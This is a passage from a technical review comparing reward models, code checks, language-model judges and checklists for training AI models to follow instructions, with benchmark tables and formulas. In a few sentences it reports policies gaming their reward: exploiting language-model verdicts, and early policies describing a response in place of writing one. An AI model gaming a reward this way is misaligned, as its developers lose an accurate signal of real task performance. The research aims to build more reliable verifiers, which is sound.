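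Another limitation of IFBench (pairs) is that its creators also designed RewardAgent. They took 500 short requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4o add three to five constraints on content, style, length, keywords or format to each. After they removed contradictory requests, GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each of the rest, and an automated check identified one that met every constraint. That check presumably relied on a language model for soft constraints, such as a humorous tone, so some labels may be wrong. RewardAgent's constraint agent doesn't check soft constraints at all, which probably limits how high RewardAgent can score.

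### Errors in routing

Peng and colleagues also measured what RewardAgent loses when the router chooses the wrong agents. In a version with perfect routing, they always ran the factuality agent on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and the constraint agent on IFBench (pairs). The results, in per cent:

| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, own routing | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
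| GPT-4o mini, perfect routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, own routing | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, perfect routing | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With perfect routing, both versions average about 75%, calculated the same way as before. That is a gain of almost 3 points for GPT-4o mini and 12 points for Llama. So when RewardAgent used the right agent, the Llama version was about as accurate as the GPT-4o mini version, and Llama's low overall score came mostly from poor routing.

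The paper doesn't report how often the router skipped a necessary agent or called an unnecessary one. It also doesn't test the simplest alternative, running both agents on every request, which would take more compute but wouldn't skip any necessary checks. Perfect routing is easier to define on these benchmarks than in practice, because each benchmark was designed around one kind of error, while a request like the penicillin example needs both checks.

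*RouteAudit* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with fixed choices of this kind on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had one answer from a small model and one from a larger model, and three language-model verifiers could help decide which to use, at a price per call. In three of four settings, one verifier chosen in advance did as well as all three together. The researchers then trained 480 routers to choose verifiers for each problem, but none beat the best fixed choice at the main price tested.

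The study's verifiers all judged whether an answer was correct, and they often made the same mistakes. RewardAgent's two agents check different properties, so routing between them may matter more. The study also could not rule out that a perfect choice of verifier for each problem would add three to five points of net value. But it shows why researchers need to compare a router with a fixed choice of verifier before crediting the router with a gain.

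RLAR, a system by Feng and colleagues, gives its router more options. The router can select an existing reward model, search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a new one, or write a program to check the answer. In the test with 50 reward models, the language model GPT-5.1 used the reward models' descriptions to choose one for each item. This raised the overall pass rate from 87.2% for the best single model to 90.4%, and the pass rate on facts from 85.3% to 90.2%.

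On constraints, the reward models GPT-5.1 chose passed 66.7% of items, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. The percentages imply only 42 constraint items, so the difference is four items. Even a perfect choice among the 50 models would have passed only 76.2%, because on the remaining items no model gave the correct response a probability above 50%. A program that checks the constraint might help with those items.

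Selecting a single tool avoids adding scores on different scales, but one tool may not cover a request that needs both a word count and a fact check. RLAR's selection also depends on developers' descriptions of their own models. Feng and colleagues note that these descriptions can be out of date and that someone could write a misleading one to get a model chosen.

### Choosing and training on better answers

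Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent for best-of-32 selection. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 32 responses to each of 500 factual questions from TriviaQA and to each prompt in two instruction-following tests, IFEval and CELLO. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini selected better responses than ArmoRM did, and perfect routing improved the results further. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4o wrote the responses, even though it is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, which checked them.

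The paper doesn't explain how an agent that compares two responses scores a set of 32. A knockout tournament would take 31 comparisons, and comparing every pair would take 496. The constraint agent doesn't have this problem because it can write its functions once and run them on all 32 responses with almost no computation.

For DPO, the team trained Zephyr-7B, a policy that had not yet received preference training, on pairs from two sources. UltraFeedback is a public dataset with four responses per prompt from various models. For the other source, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In each case, the evaluator's highest-scoring response became the chosen one and its lowest-scoring response the rejected one. All columns are in per cent except MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale:

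| Training pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, original GPT-4 labels | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, chosen by ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, chosen by RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Policy's own responses, chosen by ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
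| Policy's own responses, chosen by RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

When ArmoRM chose the training data from the policy's own responses, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. With RewardAgent choosing, accuracy was 55.3%, about the same as before training, so the agents mainly prevented a loss on this test. On the two instruction-following tests, RewardAgent's choices produced scores 5.5 and 7.6 points higher than ArmoRM's.

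The results with UltraFeedback are more mixed. RewardAgent's pairs gave the best TriviaQA and IFEval scores of the three sets but the worst CELLO and MT-Bench scores. RewardAgent's advantage may be larger with the policy's own responses because they are similar in style, so their ranking depends more on accuracy and constraints. The paper reports one result for each set of pairs, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

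The evaluator in these experiments was the cheaper Llama version, which performed close to chance on JudgeBench. Its labels still improved the policy's results on most tests. TriviaQA questions are much easier than JudgeBench's, and DPO can learn from a large set of pairs even when many labels are wrong.

### Re-tests with newer language models

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, re-ran RewardAgent with Qwen3-8B in place of GPT-4o mini. They kept ArmoRM as the reward model. These are pairwise accuracies in per cent:

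| Test | ArmoRM alone | Qwen3-8B as judge | RewardAgent with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints (IFEval part of PPE) | 58.0 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| IFBench (pairs) | 62.9 | 61.3 | 67.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro part of PPE) | 66.0 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| RM-Bench, all subjects | 67.7 | 77.9 | 69.7 |
| JudgeBench | not given | 67.5 | 59.4 |

The gain on constraints is good support for the original finding, especially on the IFEval pairs, which Peng and colleagues did not create. The gain there was 15 points, while the scores of the reward models tested on the same part of PPE spanned only about ten. On knowledge questions, however, RewardAgent did worse than Qwen3-8B and slightly worse than ArmoRM.

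The loss is larger in a re-test with a stronger language model. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran RewardAgent without search, using Qwen3.5-27B for the language-model steps. It scored 80.5% on RM-Bench and 66.3% on JudgeBench, while the same Qwen model scored 89.8% and 80.8% as a plain judge. RewardAgent was about one point ahead on RewardBench 2, but its run left out some items, so the RewardBench 2 scores are not directly comparable.

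Both re-tests include mathematics and coding, for which RewardAgent has no suitable agent, but that cannot explain the loss on the knowledge part of PPE. A likely reason is that the original design combined ArmoRM with a worse judge, GPT-4o mini, which scored 45.9% overall by itself, so ArmoRM contributed useful information. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B are better judges, but RewardAgent limits them to narrow steps, such as finding a contradiction, and still counts ArmoRM's score in full. Neither group tried replacing ArmoRM with a stronger reward model, which might recover some of the loss.

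The newer Llama-based Skywork reward model, without any agents, does better than RewardAgent on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. It has about the same number of parameters as ArmoRM, so a new version of RewardAgent could use it in ArmoRM's place with little extra compute. But its scores may be on a different scale, so the weights would need adjusting.

### Later systems let one judge combine the evidence

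Several later systems give tools to a single judge, which uses the results to produce one verdict. This removes the need to add scores from separate models, and the judge can ignore a check that is irrelevant or went wrong.

Xu and colleagues trained such a judge, TIR-Judge, to write and run Python code while comparing responses. During reinforcement learning, it gets full credit for a correct verdict only if its code runs without errors and it makes at most three tool calls. On prompts about safety and general helpfulness, it must use no tools to get full credit, so it learns to make some of the decisions about tool use that RewardAgent leaves to a separate step. The best 8-billion-parameter version scored 74.3% on IFBench (pairs), compared with 67.0% for RewardAgent with the same language model. Giving Qwen3-8B access to Python without this training lowered its score from 61.3% to 52.5%.

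TIR-Judge has no search engine, and its factuality score on RewardBench 2 is only 63.8%. OPENREWARD selects which searches to run, and its training rewards a suitable search only when the final verdict is also correct. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 91.3% on test pairs made in the same way as its training data. On two benchmarks from other sources, it averaged 78.5%, while RRM-7B, a reasoning judge without tools, averaged 78.1%. Part of OPENREWARD's skill therefore seems specific to comparing answers written with and without a source document. *ARM-Thinker* extends the approach to images and long documents, with tools that crop a picture or retrieve a page.

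Chen and colleagues' Skill-RM uses an existing language model as a judge, without further training. The judge can open written instructions that lead it to resources such as grading criteria and a Python interpreter, and it records evidence for each criterion before giving a verdict. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the average over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 83.9% to 86.2%. Putting all the same material in the prompt lowered the average to 81.0%, and adding only the Python interpreter left it almost unchanged at 83.6%.

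On those general benchmarks, Skill-RM has little advantage over the newer Skywork model, which averages 85.6% with a single calculation per response. Skill-RM's advantage is much larger on IF-RewardBench, the ranking test for instruction following. A version of Skill-RM with instructions written for that purpose reached an average Kendall correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge and 0.13 for the Skywork model.

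## Should constraints be checked by code, by a language model or by both?

In most experiments so far, using both code and a language model works best. Code is better at counting words and finding keywords, and a language model is better at judging tone. When researchers train a policy with only one kind of check, the language model produces the better policy, because code can test only a minority of what users ask for. Adding code to a good language-model checker helps only a little, and in one case generated code made the results worse.

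### How a constraint becomes a check

RewardAgent's constraint agent writes a program for every constraint it extracts. In *VERIF*, the same team (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) later added a step that decides which constraints a program can handle. *VERIF* uses three prompts to turn a request into checks. The first lists each explicit constraint and its scope, such as whether a word limit applies to the whole response or to one section. The second discards constraints that make no sense and sorts the rest by whether simple rules about words can settle them or the check requires understanding meaning. The third writes a Python function for each constraint that simple rules can settle.

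For "exactly three bullet points", the function might look like this:

```python
import re

def check_following(response):
    bullets = re.findall(r"^\s*[-*•] ", response, re.MULTILINE)
    return len(bullets) == 3
```

The function checks for three bullet points by counting the lines that begin with a hyphen, an asterisk or a round bullet, and returns True if there are three. If a response has three bullets and an indented sub-bullet under one of them, the function counts four and rejects the response, although many readers would say it has three bullet points. The function also accepts a response with two bullets and one sub-bullet. Ignoring indented lines would fix both cases, but the function would then reject a list whose bullets are all indented.

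Code that counts words has similar problems. One example in the third prompt splits the response at spaces, so it counts a hyphen at the start of a bullet as a word. A 58-word answer about penicillin with three such bullets would be counted as 61 words and fail the 60-word limit. Another example checks that the word "huge" appears three times, but it searches for those four letters anywhere, so it also counts "hugely".

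Test cases can catch some of these mistakes. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), a language model writes six test cases for each function. The system rewrites any function that doesn't run or doesn't exceed 80% accuracy, so a function can get one case wrong and still pass. The tests only help if they include the unusual response. If a model writes a function that doesn't account for sub-bullets, its tests may leave them out too.

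### Accuracy on response pairs

Peng and colleagues first compared the methods on IFBench (pairs). The language models were QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is larger but doesn't. These are the results in per cent:

| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
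| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

The first two columns cover pairs in which the rejected response breaks only that kind of constraint.

Most of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties count as errors. Peng and colleagues don't state their rule for ties, but the 13.2% for code on soft constraints is hard to explain otherwise. If the rejected response's only fault is its tone, both responses will usually pass every code check and get the same score. If ties earned half credit, code would have to score the rejected response higher in more than 73% of these pairs to end up at 13.2%, and there is no reason for a word counter to favour responses with the wrong tone.

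If ties earned half credit, the combined method would score between 58.1% and 79.1% overall, depending on how many of its failures are ties, and QwQ-32B alone would score between 37.4% and 68.7%. The published figures are therefore not comparable with RewardAgent's 75.5% on the same pairs. RewardAgent should rarely produce exact ties, because it adds ArmoRM's score, which can take any value, to the results of its checks.

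The results by type of constraint, again in per cent, show where each method works:

| Type of constraint | Code only | QwQ-32B only |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 76 | 36 |
| Length | 53 | 29 |
| Format | 39 | 29 |
| Content | 8 | 31 |
| Style | 18 | 73 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that advanced language models can reliably verify soft constraints. Their conclusion fits the result for style but not the 31% result for content.

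Code also does worse on length than one might expect, given how easily a program can count words. The extraction step may miss or misread some limits, because Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the constraints and work them into the request when they built IFBench (pairs). Some labels may also be wrong. If the team used a language model to count words when choosing the correct responses, an accurate program's count would sometimes differ.

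### Training on both kinds of check

VerIF uses the combined method as a reward for reinforcement learning. Its training set has about 22,000 requests, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Peng and colleagues built it from existing requests with good responses. They had a language model list constraints that each response met, then added those constraints to the request. This avoids most impossible combinations, because the original response already meets the added constraints. A script set the length limits from the measured length of the response.

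Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the checking code for the hard constraints in advance. The team reviewed these scripts by hand and found almost no errors, probably because most test only a length or a keyword. Soft constraints make up 77.7% of the total. They include many format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure, that a short script can't test.

During training, the policy writes 16 responses to each request. The code score is 1 if a response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B reads all the soft constraints together and gives a second score in the same way. The reward is the average of the two:

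reward = (code score + language-model score) / 2

The only possible rewards are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the penicillin request also asked for a reassuring tone. An 85-word response with the right tone would get 0.5, and so would a cold response that met the word limit and had three bullets. Multiplying the scores instead would give both responses 0.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same request:

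advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses score 1, eight score 0.5 and four score 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0 and −1.4. If all 16 responses get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that request. A tie in training therefore wastes some computation, while a wrong ranking trains the policy to favor the worse response. IFBench (pairs) counts both as errors, so its scores may be a poor guide to how well a verifier works in training.

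Peng and colleagues tested this by training the same policy, Tulu 3 SFT, with different verifiers. Besides IFEval, the team used Multi-IF, which tests conversations with several turns in several languages, and CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints. The scores are in per cent:

| Checks used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32 |
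| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39 |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 38 |

The combined method did best on all three benchmarks, but using QwQ-32B for every check came close. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, the difference is about 15 prompts. Chance could produce a gap that size, and the paper reports only one training run for each method. The evidence that adding code checks to a reasoning model helps is therefore fairly weak, although the combined method was ahead on every benchmark.

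Checking constraints with code alone produced the smallest gains, even on IFEval. Code was much more accurate than QwQ-32B on hard constraints in the pair test, so inaccuracy can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that the code-only reward covers just the one or two hard constraints in an average training request and leaves the other four or five unchecked. Training on the soft constraints alone raised IFEval by almost eight points, which suggests that some of what a policy learns from one kind of constraint carries over to another.

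The quality of the language model also mattered. Replacing QwQ-32B with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, although the two models' scores on soft constraints in the pair test were only three points apart. In training, the model has to judge about five constraints at once, which Peng and colleagues suggest requires step-by-step reasoning.

The measured reward rose faster when QwQ-32B checked everything than in the code-only run. The team suspects that a language model's verdicts may be easier to exploit than code checks.

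### Comparison with the full Tulu 3 model

The finished Tulu 3 model is a useful comparison for the VerIF policy because both started from Tulu 3 SFT. Tulu 3's developers trained the SFT model on about 271,000 preference pairs and then applied reinforcement learning with code checks for hard constraints. The finished model scores 79.7% on IFEval, five points below the VerIF policy, but is one to two points ahead on two broad tests, CFBench and FollowBench.

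The IFEval score for VerIF is probably a little too high, because Peng and colleagues also used IFEval to decide which version of the policy to keep. However, the policy's score also rose from 33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows a developer's standing instructions. Tulu 3 scored 48.9% on the same test.

VerIF did not make up for the missing preference training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the policy's score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, but Tulu 3 scored 39.9%. A reward based only on constraints gives the policy little incentive to improve an answer that already meets them. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) also reports that models' answers get worse when a request includes added constraints.

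### The cost of a language-model verifier

QwQ-32B is slow at checking responses because it writes long explanations. Each training step produces 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 requests. Checking them with QwQ-32B on eight H800 GPUs took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the step's total time.

To reduce the computation needed, Peng and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge about 130,000 responses from six models and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its written judgements. The resulting verifier, IF-Verifier-7B, takes about 120 seconds per batch on one processor. This cuts the waiting time by only a third but the processor time by a factor of twelve, from 1,440 seconds to 120.

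These are the results of training Tulu 3 SFT with each verifier, in per cent. Code checked the hard constraints every time:

| Verifier for soft constraints | IFEval | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 42 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 38 |
| The same 7B model before this training | 77.1 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 38 |

The small verifier matches QwQ-32B on FollowBench and scores four or five points lower on the other three benchmarks. It outperforms Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on IFEval and matches it on CFBench, with about a tenth as many parameters.

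### Checklists based on flawed answers

VerIF gives one verdict on all the soft constraints together. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) score each requirement separately in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although it trains the policy with DPO.

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to turn the request into yes/no questions, but these often just repeat parts of the request. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had four small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the request first. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read these answers, listed the ways a response could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. A flawed answer can reveal a requirement that the request only implies. For the penicillin request, one answer might discuss the history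 of antibiotics at length without naming a discoverer, which would suggest an item about answering the question directly.

The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests. They preferred the checklists based on flawed answers for 56% of the requests and the direct ones for 38%. The biggest difference was in how often each item tested a single thing, 90% against 68%. A policy trained with the checklists based on flawed answers scored 72.6% on IFEval, compared with 69.5% for a policy trained with the direct ones.

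The dataset covers 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Every checklist also contains one fixed item on whether the response addresses the request directly and has a suitable tone. The team added this item after early policies learned to describe a response in general terms instead of writing one.

To grade a response, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise. If a program can test the item exactly, the system also writes one and converts its result to 0 or 100. The score for the item is then the average of the two, and the overall score is a weighted average:

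item score = (average judge score + code score) / 2

overall score = Σ (weight × item score) / Σ weight

Averaging the two scores differs from VerIF, which checks hard constraints with code alone. Suppose the judge gives the 85-word penicillin answer 60 for the word limit, and a program gives it 0. The item score is 30, although the response breaks the limit. Averaging gives an exact check less weight, but it also limits the effect of a mistake by the program.

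One example shows why using both can help. The request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, and the first checklist item asked whether the text was in Spanish. One response was a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. The generated program gave it 100. The language model gave it 0 with the checklist but 100 without one. Averaging the program's score with the model's checklist score would give 50 for the item, which is too high but still well below the score of a correct translation.

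For training, the policy wrote two responses to each request. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and labelled the response with the higher overall score as chosen.

### Checklists compared with reward models

To compare evaluators, the team used each one to label pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. The reward models were ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The last two columns come from tests in which a language model compares answers to general requests. All figures are in per cent:

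| Pairs chosen by | IFEval, strict | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

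Training on pairs chosen by either reward model made the policy worse at following exact constraints. Using checklists instead left the strict IFEval score unchanged and raised the FollowBench score by almost four points. On InFoBench, which breaks each request into simpler requirements, ArmoRM did nearly as well as checklists.

IFEval also has a loose version, which accepts a response if it passes after asterisks or its first or last line are removed. On this version, the policy trained with Skywork improved slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%, while checklists raised the score to 77.3%. Much of the Skywork policy's loss on the strict version therefore probably comes from added formatting or from opening and closing remarks that break a rule. A reward model that gives polished responses higher scores could easily encourage such additions.

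On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with Skywork scored far higher than the one trained with checklists. Part of this lead comes from longer answers, but Skywork's policy still led by 41.5% to 37.1% after an adjustment for length. The two policies were close on Arena-Hard. The choice of evaluator therefore depends on what developers want to improve, since Skywork was better for general chat and checklists were better for requests with many explicit requirements.

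Checklists were also worse than Skywork at predicting preference labels. On the original RewardBench, a test of reward models, they scored 71.4% on safety and 88.5% on reasoning, while Skywork scored 93.0% and 98.1%. A checklist drawn from a harmful request may reward a response for complying with it, which would explain part of the gap. The result fits Malik and colleagues' finding that the reward models with the highest benchmark scores don't always produce the best policies.

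The comparison uses reward models from 2024. The newer Llama-based Skywork model scores almost 30 points higher on constraints in RewardBench 2 than the second version of the 27-billion-parameter model, and it might have lowered IFEval scores less or not at all.

Checklists also take much more compute. Grading the pairs took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three. Cutting the scores per item from 25 to five reduced the grading time to 40 hours. The resulting policy did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

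### When generated code helps and when it hurts

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only one half of the grading system. These are the shares of FollowBench requests for which the policy met every constraint, in per cent:

| Grading | All types | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Code only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
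| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Using both gave the best average, as in the VerIF experiments. But results on format were better without the code, while results on content were better with it, even though code can rarely test content. This doesn't fit the idea that code should check format and the judge should check meaning. Judging from the percentages, there were about 150 format requests and 125 content requests, so some of these differences could be noise.

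The results were different for Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It met every constraint on 51.7% of FollowBench requests with code and judge together, and on 55.3% with the judge alone. Its Arena-Hard score was 19.6% before training, 19.4% with code and judge together, and 23.1% with the judge alone.

The paper doesn't explain this reversal. It may happen because a base model writes incoherent text more often, and a program that checks only for a keyword or a type of character will accept it, as happened with the Spanish translation. If so, code checks should be safer for a policy that already writes coherent answers.

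The prompt for generating code tells the model to write a program only if it is completely sure the program will test the requirement exactly. It also tells the model to leave about 95% of requirements to a human expert, a role that the judge fills in practice. The Spanish example shows that a model can be too confident despite this cautious prompt. A short program can't determine whether text is in Spanish by looking at characters, even though the question sounds objective.

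### Later systems

Several later methods keep the division between code and language models. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses rules for hard constraints and a language-model judge for soft ones. *STAIF* (2026) trains on the two kinds in separate stages, using preference learning for soft constraints and verifiable rewards for hard ones. This avoids VerIF's problem of giving the same reward to a response that fails on tone and one that fails on length. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) treats the whole request as a set of logical and semantic constraints that a response must satisfy together, and uses the results to improve responses without training the policy further.

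Others rely on a language model and try to improve the checklists or the verifier. Meta's *AdvancedIF* (2025) is a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts with expert-curated checklists. It covers long conversations and standing instructions as well as single requests. Meta also trained a verifier to judge checklist items and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which raised the policy's score on the benchmark by 6.7 points.

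The highest IFEval score among these systems comes from *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and a language-model verifier judged the responses of Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. After training, Command R7B scored 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter verifier and only slightly more, 85.0%, with a 120-billion-parameter one. It also improved by two to four points on two sets of mathematics problems, although the training data contained no mathematics.

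The 85.0% is almost the same as VerIF's 84.5%. The scores show that a policy can learn to follow constraints that a program could test exactly, even when a language model checks them instead. But the two policies started from different models, so we can't conclude from the scores that code is unnecessary.

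## Does splitting the judgement help, or does the gain come from a stronger judge?

Both help, but in tests so far a stronger judge has usually helped more, and splitting the judgement has helped most when the judge is weak. The two effects are hard to separate because developers who replace a reward model with verifiers often switch to a more capable language model and give it narrower questions at the same time. Some experiments described earlier tested splitting alone by keeping the language model fixed. RewardAgent lost most of its gain when GPT-4o mini gave one direct score instead of working through separate steps, and Qwen2.5-72B chose better training pairs with a checklist than without one. Both models date from 2024, though, and newer judges have less to gain from splitting.

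### How IF-RewardBench compares judges

IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The average instruction has 5.4 constraints. Sixteen language models wrote the responses, but, as in RewardBench 2, all the responses to any one instruction come from the same model.

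Some constraints came with a checking script. For the rest, two people judged each response against each constraint, and a third settled disagreements. Wen and colleagues then turned these judgements into rankings with the strict rule described earlier, which never trades one constraint off against another. Reviewers removed about 29% of these rankings as doubtful, for example because both responses broke a constraint but one broke it more badly.

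General language models were tested as judges in two ways. In the overall test, the judge compares the responses two at a time, and the Elo formula, which is used for chess ratings, turns the results into a score for each response. In the constraint test, the judge reads one response and the checklist and answers yes or no to every item, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

The judge answers the whole checklist in one call to the model, a method from *IF-CRITIC* (2025), an earlier system by the same group. Splitting the judgement here means asking separate questions within that call.

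### The same judge with and without a checklist

The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.133 in the overall test. People reached 0.755 in the constraint test. A judge's share of the distance between them is:

share = (score − 0.133) / (0.755 − 0.133)

| Judge | Overall | By constraint | Share of distance, overall | Share, by constraint |
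|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | not given | 0.609 | not given | 77% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 | 52% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 | 22% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.178 | 0.356 | 7% | 36% |

Replacing the reward model with Gemini-3-Flash closes 61% of the gap without a checklist, and the checklist adds about 10 percentage points. With QwQ-32B, most of the gain comes from the checklist, which adds 29 points to the 7% closed by changing the model.

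Switching from GLM-4.6 without a checklist to Gemini-3-Flash with one raises the correlation by 0.302. If the checklist is added first, it raises the correlation by 0.152, and the stronger judge then adds 0.150. If the judge is changed first, the correlation rises by 0.243, and the checklist then adds only 0.059. The two effects overlap, so the stronger judge contributes between about half and four-fifths of the gain, depending on which change comes first.

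### Knowing which constraints apply

The averages hide a large difference between types of instruction. These are the changes in correlation when the judge gets a checklist:

| Judge | Single request | Longer conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.028 | +0.139 | +0.066 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.002 | +0.072 | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.038 | +0.155 | +0.207 |
| GLM-4.6 | +0.070 | +0.165 | +0.220 |
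| QwQ-32B | +0.055 | +0.155 | +0.326 |

On single requests, the checklist barely changed GPT-5-mini's scores and slightly lowered those of Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. It helped far more when the judge had to work out which earlier instructions still applied. Human annotators had already worked this out when they corrected every checklist and removed constraints that no longer held.

System prompts can also conflict with the user's instructions. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives priority to the system prompt, so the checklist leaves out the user's demands. Fifty instructions come from a source with many such conflicts. On these, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 without a checklist, meaning it usually rated the response that obeyed the user higher.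 If the published score is a simple average over instructions, leaving out these 50 would raise its overall score on system prompts without a checklist from 0.189 to about 0.38. With a checklist, it scored 0.409 on the full set.

Much of the checklist's benefit therefore seems to come from people having identified the right constraints. An automatic system has to write its own checklist, so the benchmark probably overstates what splitting would add in practice. The reference rankings also come from answers to the same checklist questions, which favours a judge that works through them.

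The checklist's advantage mostly disappears in best-of-8 selection. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions, had a language model write eight responses to each, and measured the share of constraints that the selected response met. Gemini-3-Flash's choices met 85.1% with a checklist and 85.4% without. GLM-4.6's choices met 81.7% with a checklist and 83.7% without. Of the 12 general models in this test, eight did better without the checklist.

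Ties may explain part of this. With five constraints, only six scores are possible, so several responses often tie for the top score. Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of the tied responses. Comparing every pair gives finer scores, but it takes 28 comparisons for eight responses, while a checklist takes eight passes.

### Most errors are missed violations

Wen and colleagues identify missed violations as the main weakness. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. GLM-4.6 scores 0.880 for constraints the response met and 0.531 for constraints it broke, while people score 0.923 and 0.744.

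The responses met about 75% of the constraints, so we can use these scores to estimate roughly how often judges miss violations and how often they report false ones. GLM-4.6 seems to miss more than half of all violations but wrongly reports a violation for only about 6% of the constraints a response met. Gemini-3-Flash misses about 40% of violations, and people miss about a third. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimate treats each average as if it came from a single pool of judgements.

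Judges do best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and "situation" constraints, such as answering as a particular character, where they also fall furthest behind people. Turning such a requirement into a checklist item doesn't make it much easier to decide whether a response meets it.

### How errors add up over a checklist

If a judge is right about each item 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all n answers are right is 0.95^n, which is 77% for five items and 60% for ten. A system that rejects a response after a single "no" will therefore reject more good responses as the checklist gets longer.

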